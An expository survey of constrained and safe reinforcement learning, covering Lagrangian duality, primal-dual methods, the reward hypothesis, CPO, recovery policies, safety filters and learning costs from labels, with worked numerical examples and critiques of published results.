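One solution is to choose between the two available actions with equal probability in every state. The agent then spends a third of its time in each place, which meets both requirements exactly and leaves the most time for the base.

Suppose the designer instead gives the agent a reward of 1 for each step at the base and a fixed reward, or weight, for each step in a region. The table covers every choice of weights.

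| Weights on the two regions | Policies with the highest average reward | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal | Spend no share of their time in the region with the smaller weight | That region needs a third of the time |
| Equal and below 1 | Spend half their time at the base | The other half cannot give both regions a third |
| Equal and above 1 | Spend no share of their time at the base, for example by staying in one region for ever | The best policy spends a third of its time at the base |
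| Both exactly 1 | All policies | The reward does not favour the right one |

An agent could also solve the problem without randomness by repeating a fixed cycle: base, first region twice, base, second region twice. To do so, it has to remember which region it visited last, and the three states do not include that information.

### The Lagrangian and the duality gap

Designers can let an algorithm find the penalty instead of choosing it by hand. The usual starting point is the Lagrangian,

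L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ [ J_c(π) − κ ]

where λ ≥ 0 is the Lagrange multiplier. For a fixed λ, the term λκ is the same for every policy, so maximising L is equivalent to maximising the return with a penalty of λ per unit of cost.

Let d(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches for a given λ. A feasible policy has J_c(π) ≤ κ, so its L is at least as high as its return. Therefore, d(λ) is at least as high as the best feasible return for every λ. The smallest d(λ) is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best feasible return.

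In the two-action problem, L equals 10 − 0.7λ if the agent always takes the risky action and 0.3λ if it never does. The function d(λ) is the larger of the two. It is 6.5 at λ = 5 and 4.5 at λ = 15. Its minimum is 3, at λ = 10, which equals the best feasible return, so the gap is zero.

Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, prove that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result is not obvious because return is not a concave function of the policy, and non-concave problems often have a gap.

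The proof uses the occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that a policy spends on each state and action. The average of the occupancy measures of the best policies for two budgets is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's return and cost are the averages of the two policies' returns and costs. The best return at the average of the two budgets is therefore at least as high as the average of the best returns at each. This makes the best return a concave function of the budget, and a standard theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

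Paternain and colleagues also show that the gap stays small if a neural network can approximate every policy closely enough. This result does not extend to every constrained problem. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which the gap is positive when the transition probabilities are uncertain but disappears when they are known exactly.

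### The right value without the right policy

Even with no gap, finding the best multiplier and then running ordinary reinforcement learning on the penalised reward may not solve a constrained problem. In the two-action problem, the best multiplier is 10, and it gives the correct optimal value of 3. But at λ = 10 every policy reaches L = 3, including one that always takes the risky action.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state that every solution of the constrained problem maximises the Lagrangian at the best multiplier, but other policies may maximise it too. In the monitoring problem all policies do, so finding a solution among them is as hard as solving the original problem.

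This happens because the best return in the two-action problem increases linearly with the budget κ, as 10κ, until κ reaches 1. The best multiplier is the slope of that line, so it is 10 for every budget below 1.

Szepesvári compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice has the same expected winnings whatever she does. But unless she also plays each move a third of the time, Bob can change his strategy to exploit her. Similarly, the right policy is the one that still does well if someone readjusts the multiplier afterwards.

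### Adjusting the multiplier during training

Primal-dual algorithms adjust the policy and the multiplier together. After each round they raise the multiplier if cost was over budget and lower it if cost was under budget:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + η (measured cost − κ) }

Suppose the agent faces the two-action problem repeatedly, with step size η = 1 and a starting multiplier of 9.95, and always maximises the penalised reward. It takes the risky action, and the multiplier rises by 0.7 to 10.65. It then takes the safe action, which lowers the multiplier by 0.3 per round, until the multiplier is below 10. After ten rounds the multiplier is back at 9.95 and the agent has taken the risky action three times, so its average cost is exactly 0.3 and its average return is 3.

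The run as a whole is optimal, but no single round uses the optimal policy. If the designer stops training and deploys the latest policy, that policy will either exceed the budget more than threefold or earn no reward.

Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that primal-dual methods converge to the optimal solution under mild assumptions. Two years later the same four researchers, with Calvo-Fullana as first author, argued that such methods do not in general converge to an optimal policy. They ran one on the monitoring problem for 400,000 rounds of ten steps, and the policy kept switching between staying in a region and leaving it. The policy also reacted late, in one case switching about 8,000 rounds after the multiplier crossed the critical value of 1, because it first had to be relearned.

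Szepesvári argues that the multiplier should change faster than the policy, whereas almost all the papers he had seen do the opposite. He simulates a problem with one state and two actions in which the best policy takes each action half the time. The policy settles at one half when the multiplier is faster, though slowly and with oscillations, but keeps swinging between the extremes when the multiplier is slower. He had not seen a complete proof that a faster multiplier works in general.

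Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, use the slower multiplier. They prove that their method converges to a feasible policy, assuming among other things that every local minimum of the cost is feasible. They do not claim that this policy is optimal. Their convergence result is hard to reconcile with Szepesvári's example, which seems to meet the assumptions they list.

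Their experiments still show why people prefer a learned multiplier to a fixed one. Six simulated robots had to move forward while keeping average motor torque below 25%. Each table cell gives torque, then reward.

| Robot | No penalty | Weight 0.00001 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 100 | Learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4%; 94 | 37.4%; 65 | 32.8%; 17 | 2.4%; 12 | 24.0%; 73 |
| Walker | 24.6%; 3,364 | 28.4%; 3,199 | 13.6%; 824 | 17.8%; 266 | 25.2%; 592 |
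| Hopper | 31.5%; 2,611 | 31.4%; 1,768 | 15.7%; 866 | 14.3%; 329 | 26.0%; 1,139 |
| Humanoid | 28.6%; 617 | 28.1%; 617 | 28.5%; 1,152 | 30.5%; 119 | 24.3%; 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8%; 2,990 | 40.8%; 2,462 | 13.9%; 0 | 13.9%; −2 | 26.7%; 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7%; 1,313 | 35.9%; 1,234 | 16.6%; 1,012 | 16.7%; 957 | 15.2%; 1,032 |

A fixed penalty weight of 0.1 kept four robots within the limit, but not the swimmer or the humanoid. The half-cheetah resembles the two-action problem in that it went well over the limit with a small weight and earned no reward with a larger one. Learning the multiplier produced a policy between these two.

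Some untested fixed weight might have done as well as the learned multiplier on these robots, since Tessler and colleagues tried only three positive weights, spread over seven orders of magnitude. The learned multiplier also ended slightly over the limit on three robots. On the walker, the agent with no penalty was within the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

### The multiplier as part of the state

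Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose to keep updating the multiplier after training instead of extracting one final policy. During training, the agent is given many values of λ alongside the ordinary state and learns the behaviour that maximises the penalised reward for each. This is ordinary reinforcement learning on a larger state, so any standard algorithm will do. Once deployed, the agent measures its cost, updates λ by the rule above and follows the behaviour it learned for the current value.

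The multiplier then keeps a running record of cost against the budget. As long as it stays above zero, its change since the start is η times the total amount by which cost has exceeded the budget. In the monitoring problem, the weight on a neglected region grows until the agent goes there.

The guarantee has two parts. In the long run, the average cost of the agent's actual behaviour is within budget with probability 1. Its expected average reward is also within ηB²/2 of the best possible, where B is the largest difference between a single step's cost and the budget. The theorem assumes that:

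- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- the difference between cost and budget is bounded at every step;
- the average cost in each round is an unbiased estimate of the current policy's long-run cost;
- the agent has learned the best penalised behaviour for every λ it meets.

A variant of the theorem replaces the assumption about unbiased estimates with a suitable choice of round length.

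In a test with four regions, the agent had to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in them, respectively. It met all four requirements in each of 100 runs of 200,000 steps. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) also enlarges the state to handle constraints on long-run averages.

An algorithm can meet its safety budget in the long run and still act dangerously at the start. The published algorithm begins with a multiplier of zero, so the agent initially ignores cost. In the two-action problem with η = 1, the agent would take the risky action in each of the first fifteen rounds, for a total cost of 15 when the budget allows 4.5. With η = 0.1, which brings the guaranteed return closer to the best possible, it would do so for 143 rounds. The excess becomes negligible when averaged over a long enough run, but the early harm still matters if the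 costs are injuries.

Starting with a multiplier just above 10 would avoid this, but the designer may not know the right value. A much higher starting value is also safe, but it reduces return. A multiplier that starts at 100 would take 300 rounds to fall to 10, and the agent would earn nothing in the meantime.

### The objection that a correct reward already counts safety

Someone who favours a single reward can reply that these examples only seem to need a budget because the reward is incomplete. The argument has three premises:

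1. Any goal can be expressed as maximising expected total reward.
2. Safety is part of the designer's goal, so a correct reward already gives it the right weight.
3. An agent that maximises a correct reward does what the designer wants.

If all three are true, a designer whose agent is unsafe should correct the reward, not add a constraint.

Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the premise that reward can express any goal. In *Reward is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton make the related claim that maximising reward can account for intelligence and all its abilities. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley object to the reliance on a single number for reward.

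In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) describe a goal as a ranking of possible histories and of gambles between them. They show that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent this ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. Four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, and the fifth concerns how preferences change when the same step comes before two histories. Constrained problems can violate two of the standard axioms, independence and continuity.

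Independence requires that if A is better than B, then a gamble between A and some C is better than the same gamble between B and C. In the two-action problem, let A be the policy that takes the risky action 30% of the time, B the policy that always takes it, and C the policy that always takes the safe action. A is better than B because B exceeds the budget. Now compare a gamble that follows A with probability 0.3 and C otherwise with the same gamble between B and C. The gamble with A has a return of 0.9 and a cost of 0.09. The gamble with B has a return of 3 and a cost of 0.3. It is better because it is also within budget and has a higher return. No reward can produce this reversal, because the expected reward of a gamble is the weighted average of the expected rewards of its parts.

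Continuity requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Let A be the 30% policy again, B the safe action and C the policy that always takes the risky action. Any gamble with a chance of C, however small, goes over budget and is worse than B. The only other gamble is A itself, which is better than B. So no gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B, and continuity fails.

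A defender of the reward hypothesis can answer that this counts against budgets. If every unit of harm is equally bad, its penalty should be constant, because harm does not become worse when the average passes 0.3. Suppose that, for everyone concerned, each unit of harm is as bad as losing 4 units of reward. Always taking the risky action then has a net value of 6, while keeping to the budget is worth only 1.8. This argument seems right when the designer knows how bad harm is relative to reward and is free to act on it.

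The answer is less convincing when the limit comes from elsewhere, such as a licence that caps the failure rate. The operator then has to meet the limit, however much reward it would accept in exchange for a failure. People may also refuse to name any such amount. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the reward hypothesis excludes goals that cannot be compared or that have no common measure.

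*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also proves that no reward on the given states can express certain tasks, and provides efficient algorithms that decide whether a given task is one of them. Suppose a robot passes two doors and must lock exactly one, but its state does not include whether it locked the first. If "lock, leave" and "leave, lock" both earn the highest possible total M, the four rewards involved add up to 2M. "Lock, lock" and "leave, leave" use the same four rewards, and neither can earn more than M, so both wrong policies must earn exactly M, the same as the right ones.

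Skalse and Abate (2024) find in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that a single Markovian reward cannot express most multi-objective tasks, most risk-sensitive tasks or most modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do. Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2021) show in *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* that a reward which stays the same over time cannot capture a broad class of problems, including constrained ones.

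Even when a reward could give safety the right weight, that weight is hard to find in practice. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that suitable weights depend on the transition probabilities, which the designer usually does not know.

The premise that maximising a correct reward produces the desired behaviour fails when policies tie. In the two-action problem, the best available penalty is 10, which makes every mix of the two actions equally good. A designer could break the tie with a bonus for randomness, such as the entropy bonus that *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) includes in its framework. With a bonus of weight 1, a penalty of about 10.85 makes the agent take the risky action 30% of the time. A penalty of 10.5 raises that to about 38%, so the designer has to know the right penalty very accurately. The bonus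 also depends on the agent's action probabilities as well as on what happens, so it is not a reward in the sense of the hypothesis.

Szepesvári concludes that combining the rewards into one is not enough when there are constraints, but that algorithms built for a single reward can still handle most of the problem if a separate procedure keeps adjusting the weights on the rewards.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

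Some budgets can be expressed as a reward once the agent can see how much it has left. In *Sauté RL*, Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022) move the constraint into the state and change the objective to match, aiming to satisfy the constraint with probability 1. Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then solve the new problem, and a policy can carry over from one budget to another.

The bookkeeping is simple. Let z be the remaining budget, starting at κ. Without discounting, each step reduces z by that step's cost. If the constraint discounts cost by γ, the update is

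z ← (z − c)/γ

because whatever remains after this step pays for costs that count for less. The designer then adds a large penalty for letting z fall below zero.

Suppose the agent faces the two-action choice ten times in a row, with a total budget of 3 and a penalty of 20 for each risky action beyond it. An agent that sees its remaining budget takes the risky action three times and then stops, so it returns 30 and never exceeds the budget. An agent that takes the risky action at random 30% of the time has the same average return and cost, but it exceeds the budget in about 35% of runs.

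The fixed penalty works here because the constraint now applies to each run. Bowling and colleagues point out that the four standard axioms are enough to guarantee that a reward exists if it may depend on the whole history. A large finite penalty for overspending is consistent with those axioms, and it depends on the history only through the remaining budget.

A budget on the average cost across runs is different, because whether one outcome is acceptable depends on how often the others occur. In the original problem, with a single choice and a budget of 0.3, the risky action costs more than the whole budget, so an agent with its remaining budget in its state never takes that action and returns 0 instead of 3. Adding more history to the state doesn't help. If every available action carried even a tiny risk of a cost of 1, no policy could keep every run within the budget, although many might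 keep the average within it.

McMahan's method for finding policies without randomness makes this dependence explicit. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to be clear or foggy. Driving fast earns 10 either way, but its expected cost is 0.1 in clear weather and 0.5 in fog, while driving slowly earns nothing and has no cost. With a budget of 0.05, the best policy drives fast only when it is clear, for an average return of 5. The agent cannot work this out from a record of past cost, because that cost is zero at the start of the day in either kind of weather.

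McMahan therefore adds to the state the return that the agent still has to earn, and has the agent minimise cost. With a target of 5, the agent plans to earn 10 in clear weather and 0 in fog, because this meets the target on average at the lowest cost. Solving the problem exactly is NP-hard, but rounding the targets gives a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time. The method handles a constraint on the average, on the total in every run, or on the running total at every step, but not a chance constraint or several constraints at once. It also needs the transition probabilities, because the agent cannot divide its target between clear and foggy days without knowing how likely each is.

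## Methods that keep safety separate from reward

An agent that tracks its remaining budget still needs a cost signal to measure how much it has used. Methods that keep this signal separate from the reward differ in where they use it.

| Family | What is separate | What happens at each decision |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained optimisation | The training objective | One policy acts, and training limits its expected cost |
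| Two policies | The policy | One policy proposes an action, and another can change it |
| Safety filter | The path from policy to environment | A filter replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out |

Two-policy methods and filters overlap, because a second policy that steps in only when it predicts danger works as a safety filter.

### Constrained policy optimisation

Achiam, Held and colleagues introduced Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) in 2017. It trains a single policy but estimates return and cost separately. Each update has four steps:

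1. Run the current policy and record its rewards and costs.
2. Estimate how small changes in the policy's parameters would affect expected return and expected cost.
3. Among changes that keep the predicted cost within budget and alter the action probabilities only slightly, choose the one that raises return most.
4. If no such change exists, choose the one that lowers cost fastest.

In the earlier example with two parameters, the return gradient is (4, 0) and the safety gradient is (−1, 1). Suppose an update can have a length of at most 0.1.

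| Current cost | Update | Change in return | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 below budget | (0.1, 0) | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| At the budget | (0.071, 0.071) | +0.28 | 0 |
| 0.05 above budget | (0.041, 0.091) | +0.16 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 above budget | (−0.071, 0.071) | −0.28 | −0.14 |

Here, the budget determines how much the update favours safety, so nobody has to choose a penalty weight. In the last row, no permitted update can bring cost back within budget, so the method ignores return.

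The predictions in step 3 are straight-line approximations, so the new policy can still exceed the budget. Achiam and colleagues prove that the excess is at most

√(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ limits the change in the action probabilities and ε is the largest change in expected future cost that the new policy's next action causes in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the bound is about 1,400ε. Even if ε is only 0.01, the policy could exceed its budget by 14. Typical updates should do much better than this worst case, but the guarantee is too loose for a serious hazard. In the *ROSARL* tests, CPO often crashed even with a budget of zero.

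AlwaysSafe, an algorithm by Simão and colleagues, avoids such violations by giving the agent a simplified model of the features that affect cost before it starts learning. In the warehouse, these might be the positions of the robot and the workers, but not the parcels. The agent can then calculate a policy's expected cost before trying it, and stay within budget while it learns about rewards. The method needs someone to supply a correct model.

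### A second policy for safety

SEditor, which Yu, Xu and Zhang introduced in 2022, divides the work of learning a task and avoiding danger between two policies. One proposes an action that should earn a high return, and the other edits the action to reduce its expected cost.

The editor also receives a penalty if its change lowers the estimated return. For example, if the proposed action has an estimated return of 9, the penalty is 0.5 for an edited action with an estimated return of 8.5 and zero for one with 9.2. This favours the safe action that interferes least with the task, but errors in the return estimates can affect the editor's choices.

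Recovery RL separates the two policies further. Its recovery policy ignores the task and takes over only when a safety critic's learned estimate of future cost is too high for the proposed action. The choice of which policy's future behaviour to base that estimate on matters a great deal.

Recovery RL's critic estimates risk as if the task policy will stay in control, so many safe states look dangerous while that policy is untrained. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compare this to a beginner driver who keeps leaving a narrow road. The driver may conclude that narrow roads are dangerous and never practise on them again. Their critic instead estimates risk as if the recovery policy will take over, like an instructor who can steer the car back.

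Suppose the discount factor for cost is 0.9 and the critic blocks any action with a discounted crash risk above 0.35. If the beginner has an 80% chance of crashing five steps later, the discounted risk is 0.8 × 0.9⁵, or about 0.47, so Recovery RL blocks the road. If the instructor could always prevent the crash, the new critic estimates a risk of zero, and the beginner can keep practising.

Zhang and colleagues prove that their change never shrinks the set of policies the agent may try. They also prove that the agent never enters a dead-end, a state from which every policy fails, if four conditions hold:

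- transitions are not random;
- the agent starts in a safe state;
- failure follows within H steps of entering a dead-end;
- the critic is exact and uses a threshold of γ^H, where γ is the discount factor for cost.

The threshold of 0.35 in the driving example is 0.9¹⁰, which suits failures that occur within ten steps. For failures a hundred steps away, the threshold would be about 0.00003, and a neural network could hardly estimate risk that accurately. The same difficulty made penalties for distant failures so large, and a discount factor closer to 1 reduces it.

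The researchers train the recovery policy and critic on recorded data before the agent starts its task, then keep them fixed. This protects the agent during later training, but the data must include some unsafe episodes. They report better performance and fewer violations than earlier methods in simulated control tasks.

### Emergency and regular control

A recovery policy that works well with one task policy might fail with a riskier one. In *Safety-Focused Reinforcement Learning Using Risk-Sensitive Coupled Control*, Lin, Moothedath and Borkar (2026) therefore train an emergency controller against the worst action that the regular controller could take. At each step, each controller chooses an action, and the two actions together determine what happens next.

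The emergency controller tries to keep the system in a set of safe states for as long as possible. Under a fixed policy, the probability of staying safe for n steps eventually shrinks in proportion to Λⁿ, for some number Λ between 0 and 1. If every step carries a 1% chance of leaving the safe set, Λ is 0.99 and the chance of lasting 100 steps is about 37%. The controller maximises Λ. If Λ = 1, the probability of staying safe does not shrink exponentially.

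The regular controller minimises the average task cost, such as the time needed to reach a goal. It learns as if the system will always stay in the safe set, and relies on the emergency controller to keep it there. The algorithm updates the safety estimates faster than the task estimates, so that the regular controller can treat the emergency controller as almost fixed.

Lin and colleagues prove that if some emergency policy can keep the system safe forever whatever the regular controller does, then the exact emergency policy that training approaches in the limit also keeps it safe forever. The proof does not cover exploration or a policy deployed after a finite amount of training.

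They tested the method in a five-by-five grid with three hazardous squares and in a simplified car-navigation task with 169 safe states. Across 100 training runs per task, the final policies had a violation probability of exactly zero and a high probability of reaching the goal. Two other methods reached the goal less often and had high violation probabilities.

In both tasks, the emergency controller could choose an action called Shield, which blocks every move into a hazard. The method therefore had to learn when to use a perfect safety device rather than how to avoid hazards, and always choosing Shield would have been equally safe. The competing methods had the same action and did not use it reliably, so the result shows an advantage in learning, but it provides little evidence about systems without such a device. The car task also violates the proof's assumption that the system can get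 from any safe state to any other.

### Safety filters and the best safe policy

A filter separates safety from reward even more strictly, because the task policy can propose any action but only safe ones reach the environment. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues prove that a filter need not limit what an agent can learn if it blocks no more actions than safety requires, though many researchers expect it to.

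These methods start from a set of failure states that the agent must never enter. Looking one step ahead is not enough to avoid them, because the agent could still enter a dead end, a state from which every path leads to failure.

The filter therefore protects a smaller set, Ω*, which contains every state from which some policy can avoid failure forever with probability 1. An action is safe in a state s if every possible next state is in Ω*. Write A_safe(s) for the set of safe actions and φ(s, a) for the action that the filter carries out when the agent proposes a. A perfect filter satisfies two conditions:

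1. φ(s, a) is in A_safe(s) for every proposed action a.
2. φ(s, a) = a whenever a is already in A_safe(s).

So the filter never lets an unsafe action through and never changes a safe one. The theorem makes three claims about training with such a filter in place:

- The agent stays in Ω* throughout training, whatever its policy proposes.
- An algorithm that converges in ordinary Markov decision processes also converges with the filter.
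- A policy whose return is within some small amount of the best possible with the filter is, when run through the same filter, within that amount of the best safe policy's return.

The third claim has a short proof. Let V(s) be the highest return available from state s. With the filter in place, V satisfies

V(s) = max over all actions a of { r(s, φ(s, a)) + γ E[V(s′)] }

where s′ is the state that follows the filtered action. Without a filter, but with the agent restricted to safe actions, it satisfies

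V(s) = max over a in A_safe(s) of { r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)] }

The filter's first condition ensures that φ(s, a) is always a safe action, and the second ensures that every safe action equals φ(s, a) for some action a. Both equations therefore take a maximum over the same safe actions. Because γ is below 1, each equation has only one bounded solution, so the two solutions are the same.

The theorem assumes that:

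- at least one state is in Ω*, and every episode starts there;
- rewards are bounded, and rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time;
- a perfect filter exists and stays the same.

The convergence claim also needs the algorithm's usual conditions to hold with the filter in place, such as enough exploration.

In the warehouse, a perfect filter makes the robot wait whenever a worker is in the aisle, so the best policy under the filter has a return of 8.991. The theorem compares this with the best return of any policy that never hits a worker, which is also 8.991. Driving on still returns 9. Unsafe policies can therefore earn more, but the theorem shows that the filter lowers the best return no further than the safety requirement itself does.

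A cruder filter could reduce the return much more. If it banned the aisle altogether, the robot would have to take the corridor, for a return of 7.29. The filter must therefore be permissive enough to allow good safe actions. A designer with an imperfect model of the danger has to weigh the risk that a cautious filter will block such actions against the risk that a lenient one will let accidents through.

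The filter has to stay in place after training. In the warehouse, proposing to drive on and proposing to wait have the same result under the filter, so training gives the agent no incentive to stop proposing the unsafe action. If someone removed the filter at deployment, the robot might hit a worker.

Adding a filter only after training can also cause problems, because the task policy may keep producing actions that the filter rejects. Oh and colleagues cite earlier work in which such policies oscillated. The robot-arm policy in *SafeDojo* completed fewer tasks with the AEGIS filter, but the filter was added after training, so the result does not contradict the theorem.

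The safety requirement is equivalent to a budget of zero, so the theorem does not help with a positive budget. If every available action carries some risk, however small, Ω* is empty and the theorem does not apply.

### Filters in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in Safety Gymnasium, a successor to Safety Gym. In the Goal task, the car drives to a target without hitting pillars or walls. In the Circle task, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside a square wall.

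Exact methods for calculating a perfect filter do not scale beyond about six continuous state variables, and the car has at least 40 measurements. The researchers instead trained a fallback policy to stay safe and built two approximate filters around it. The value-based filter uses a learned estimate to judge whether the situation is safe. The rollout-based filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy, and allows the action only if the car can come to a stop safely.

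They ran each method five times, for 100,000 steps on Goal and 150,000 on Circle. They compared the filters with CPO and with soft actor–critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that ignores cost.

| Method | Violations while learning the task | Final return |
|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based filter | None on either task | Similar to SAC on Goal, highest on Circle |
| SAC with value-based filter | Some, but fewer than SAC alone or CPO | Similar to SAC on both tasks |
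| SAC alone | Second most on Goal, most on Circle | Similar to the filtered methods on Goal |
| CPO | Most on Goal, second most on Circle | Much lower on both tasks |

With longer training, CPO caught up on Goal. On Circle, it reached about the same return as SAC alone, which was still lower than the return with the rollout-based filter. The filter also sped up learning on Circle, probably because the car spent less time on attempts that would have ended at the wall.

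These counts leave out any crashes that happened while the researchers trained the filter's fallback policy. The extended version of *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) states that this training took two million steps, 13 to 20 times as long as the task training. Any crashes happened in a simulator, but a designer without a simulator could not build this filter safely in the same way. One filter can serve many tasks as long as the environment and the failure states stay the same, so the extra training may be worthwhile.

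The results are also weak evidence about tasks where unsafe behaviour earns high reward. In both tasks, a violation ended the episode, so the reward already discouraged crashing. If unsafe behaviour did earn more reward, a filtered agent should earn less than an unfiltered one, and the theorem would still hold.

### Guardian and the meaning of an unsafe action

*GUARDIAN* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines a learner trained to earn reward with a guardian, a filter that replaces each unsafe action with the closest safe one. The learner uses both recorded data and new experience. A rule supplied in advance defines which actions are safe in each state.

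In Oh and colleagues' method, the agent records the action it proposed, so it learns what the filter will do with unsafe proposals. Guardian instead records the action the agent carried out, so the new experience contains no unsafe actions and the agent cannot learn their value from it. Guardian considers only safe actions when it estimates future return, to stop errors in the estimated value of unsafe actions from spreading.

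Cai and colleagues prove that these estimates converge, using an argument much like the one for the filter theorem. They assume that every state has at least one safe action. A rule that looks only one step ahead may not meet this assumption, because it could let the agent enter a dead end, where it eventually runs out of safe actions.

On Atari 100k, a benchmark of 26 video games with 100,000 steps of training each, the full Guardian method averaged 3.02, where 1 is human performance. The best rival averaged 2.69, and RLPD, which Guardian builds on, averaged 2.07. Guardian's median score of 1.25 was almost the same as the best rival's 1.23.

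Removing parts of the method lowered its scores:

| Version | Amidar | Crazy Climber | Qbert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 286 | 124,632 | 17,464 |
| Without the guardian | 172 | 102,264 | 13,867 |
| Without the restriction on future estimates | 193 | 108,962 | 13,478 |

In the game Seaquest, the median time to the first violation was 9,634 steps, compared with 4,156 for the next best safety method. An agent that took only safe actions would never commit a violation, so either the rule missed some dangers or the test ran without the guardian.

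These numbers need some caution because the paper gives different scores for the same method and game in different places, such as 7,245 and 3,062 for Seaquest, and two of its figures have placeholder captions. The choice of benchmark matters more. A player who loses a life in an Atari game usually loses points as well, so safety and return tend to go together. The paper claims to break the trade-off between safety and performance, but higher scores in these games cannot show that an agent can stay safe without losing return when unsafe behaviour earns high reward.

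### Learning the cost from labelled episodes

All these methods need information about what is unsafe. The agent could learn this from the reward if danger reliably lowered it, but where safety and reward are unrelated or in conflict, the information has to come from another source. A designer can write a cost function by hand, though this means anticipating every kind of unsafe behaviour. People can also label individual actions, which is slow, or judge whole episodes.

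Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, use labels that show only whether a whole episode, or part of one, was safe. The agent knows neither the cost function nor the budget. Their method, TraCeS, must infer which steps made an episode unsafe.

The method trains a neural network to estimate the probability that an episode is still safe after each step. Each step's score is the new probability divided by the previous one. If the estimates after four steps are 0.98, 0.98, 0.49 and 0.49, the scores are 0.98, 1, 0.5 and 1, so the third step accounts for most of the drop. The scores multiply to 0.49, the estimated probability that the whole episode is safe. The method assumes that the probability of still being safe never rises during an episode, which means that later actions cannot undo earlier harm.

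Standard constrained methods add costs, so TraCeS uses the negative logarithms of the scores as costs. For the four scores, these are about 0.02, 0, 0.69 and 0. To make at least 90% of episodes safe, the method limits the expected total cost to −log 0.9, or about 0.105.

Without discounting, this limit is stricter than necessary. Suppose that 95% of a policy's episodes are certain to be safe and the other 5% each have a 1% chance of being safe. The average probability of safety is about 95%, which meets the target, but the expected total cost is 0.05 × 4.6 = 0.23, more than twice the limit.

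However, TraCeS discounts these costs, which can make the limit too weak. With γ = 0.99, a step that halves the probability of safety at t = 200 adds only 0.69 × 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.09, to the discounted cost. A policy that does this in every episode meets the limit even though half of its episodes are unsafe.

Low and Kumar tested TraCeS on twelve simulated control tasks with a true budget of 25 unsafe steps per episode. They compared it with PPO-Lagrangian and RLSF. PPO-Lagrangian, a standard method with an adaptive multiplier, was given the true cost and budget. RLSF was given the budget but learned the cost from labels. The table shows average reward and cost on six of the tasks.

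| Task | PPO-Lagrangian | RLSF | TraCeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| PointCircle1 | 46.6; 21.5 | 41.9; 1.6 | 43.2; 16.2 |
| CarCircle1 | 18.3; 23.5 | 14.3; 33.8 | 17.4; 11.3 |
| Ant | 3,313; 14.4 | 2,221; 5.8 | 2,885; 19.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,008; 2.1 | 2,469; 0.5 | 2,373; 22.4 |
| Hopper | 1,046; 29.1 | 1,578; 20.4 | 1,611; 17.1 |
| Walker2d | 2,682; 10.3 | 2,798; 0.3 | 2,211; 24.1 |

TraCeS's average cost stayed within the budget in all twelve tasks, even though the method had little information. On HalfCheetah and Walker2d, however, it earned less reward and had a higher cost than either competing method. Its average cost on Walker2d was so close to the budget that some of the eight training runs probably exceeded it.

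A simpler version that estimated the cost of each step and the budget separately did much worse on some tasks, with an average cost of 284 on Hopper. The labels cannot determine both quantities, because raising the estimated budget and an episode's estimated cost by the same amount leaves the prediction unchanged.

The learned cost also reflects how people label episodes. TraCeS usually assigned the most blame around the step where the true total cost reached 25, because that is where the label changes from safe to unsafe. The earlier unsafe steps were just as harmful but received less blame.

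A computer program labelled the episodes in these tests, so the labels contained no human errors or disagreements. The method used about 2,700 to 5,800 labelled episodes for each task in the table. People could probably provide that many labels for an important application, but they could label only harm that was visible in a recording.

### Learning constraints from demonstrations

In inverse constrained reinforcement learning, an agent can also infer a constraint from what experts avoid. If the reward is known and an expert keeps passing up a more rewarding action, the expert may be obeying a rule. In the warehouse, a human operator who always waits for workers gives up a little return each time, so an algorithm could infer that driving on is forbidden.

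Learning constraints from demonstrations works best when safety and return conflict. If the safe action also earned the most reward, the demonstrations would look the same with or without a constraint, so the algorithm would learn nothing about the danger. The agent might not need the constraint for that task, but may lack it when the reward changes.

The inference also depends on the expert's skill. It can produce a rule that does not exist if an operator waits out of habit, or treat dangerous shortcuts as acceptable if the operator sometimes takes them. Low and Kumar argue that demonstrations that are both safe and highly rewarding are hard to collect, which is one reason they use labelled episodes of any quality.

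### Reward and cost models for language models

Developers commonly fine-tune language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model learns to produce responses that score highly. If people give one overall judgement of each pair, the reward model's score combines helpfulness and harm, so a detailed answer to a dangerous question might score well because it is helpful.

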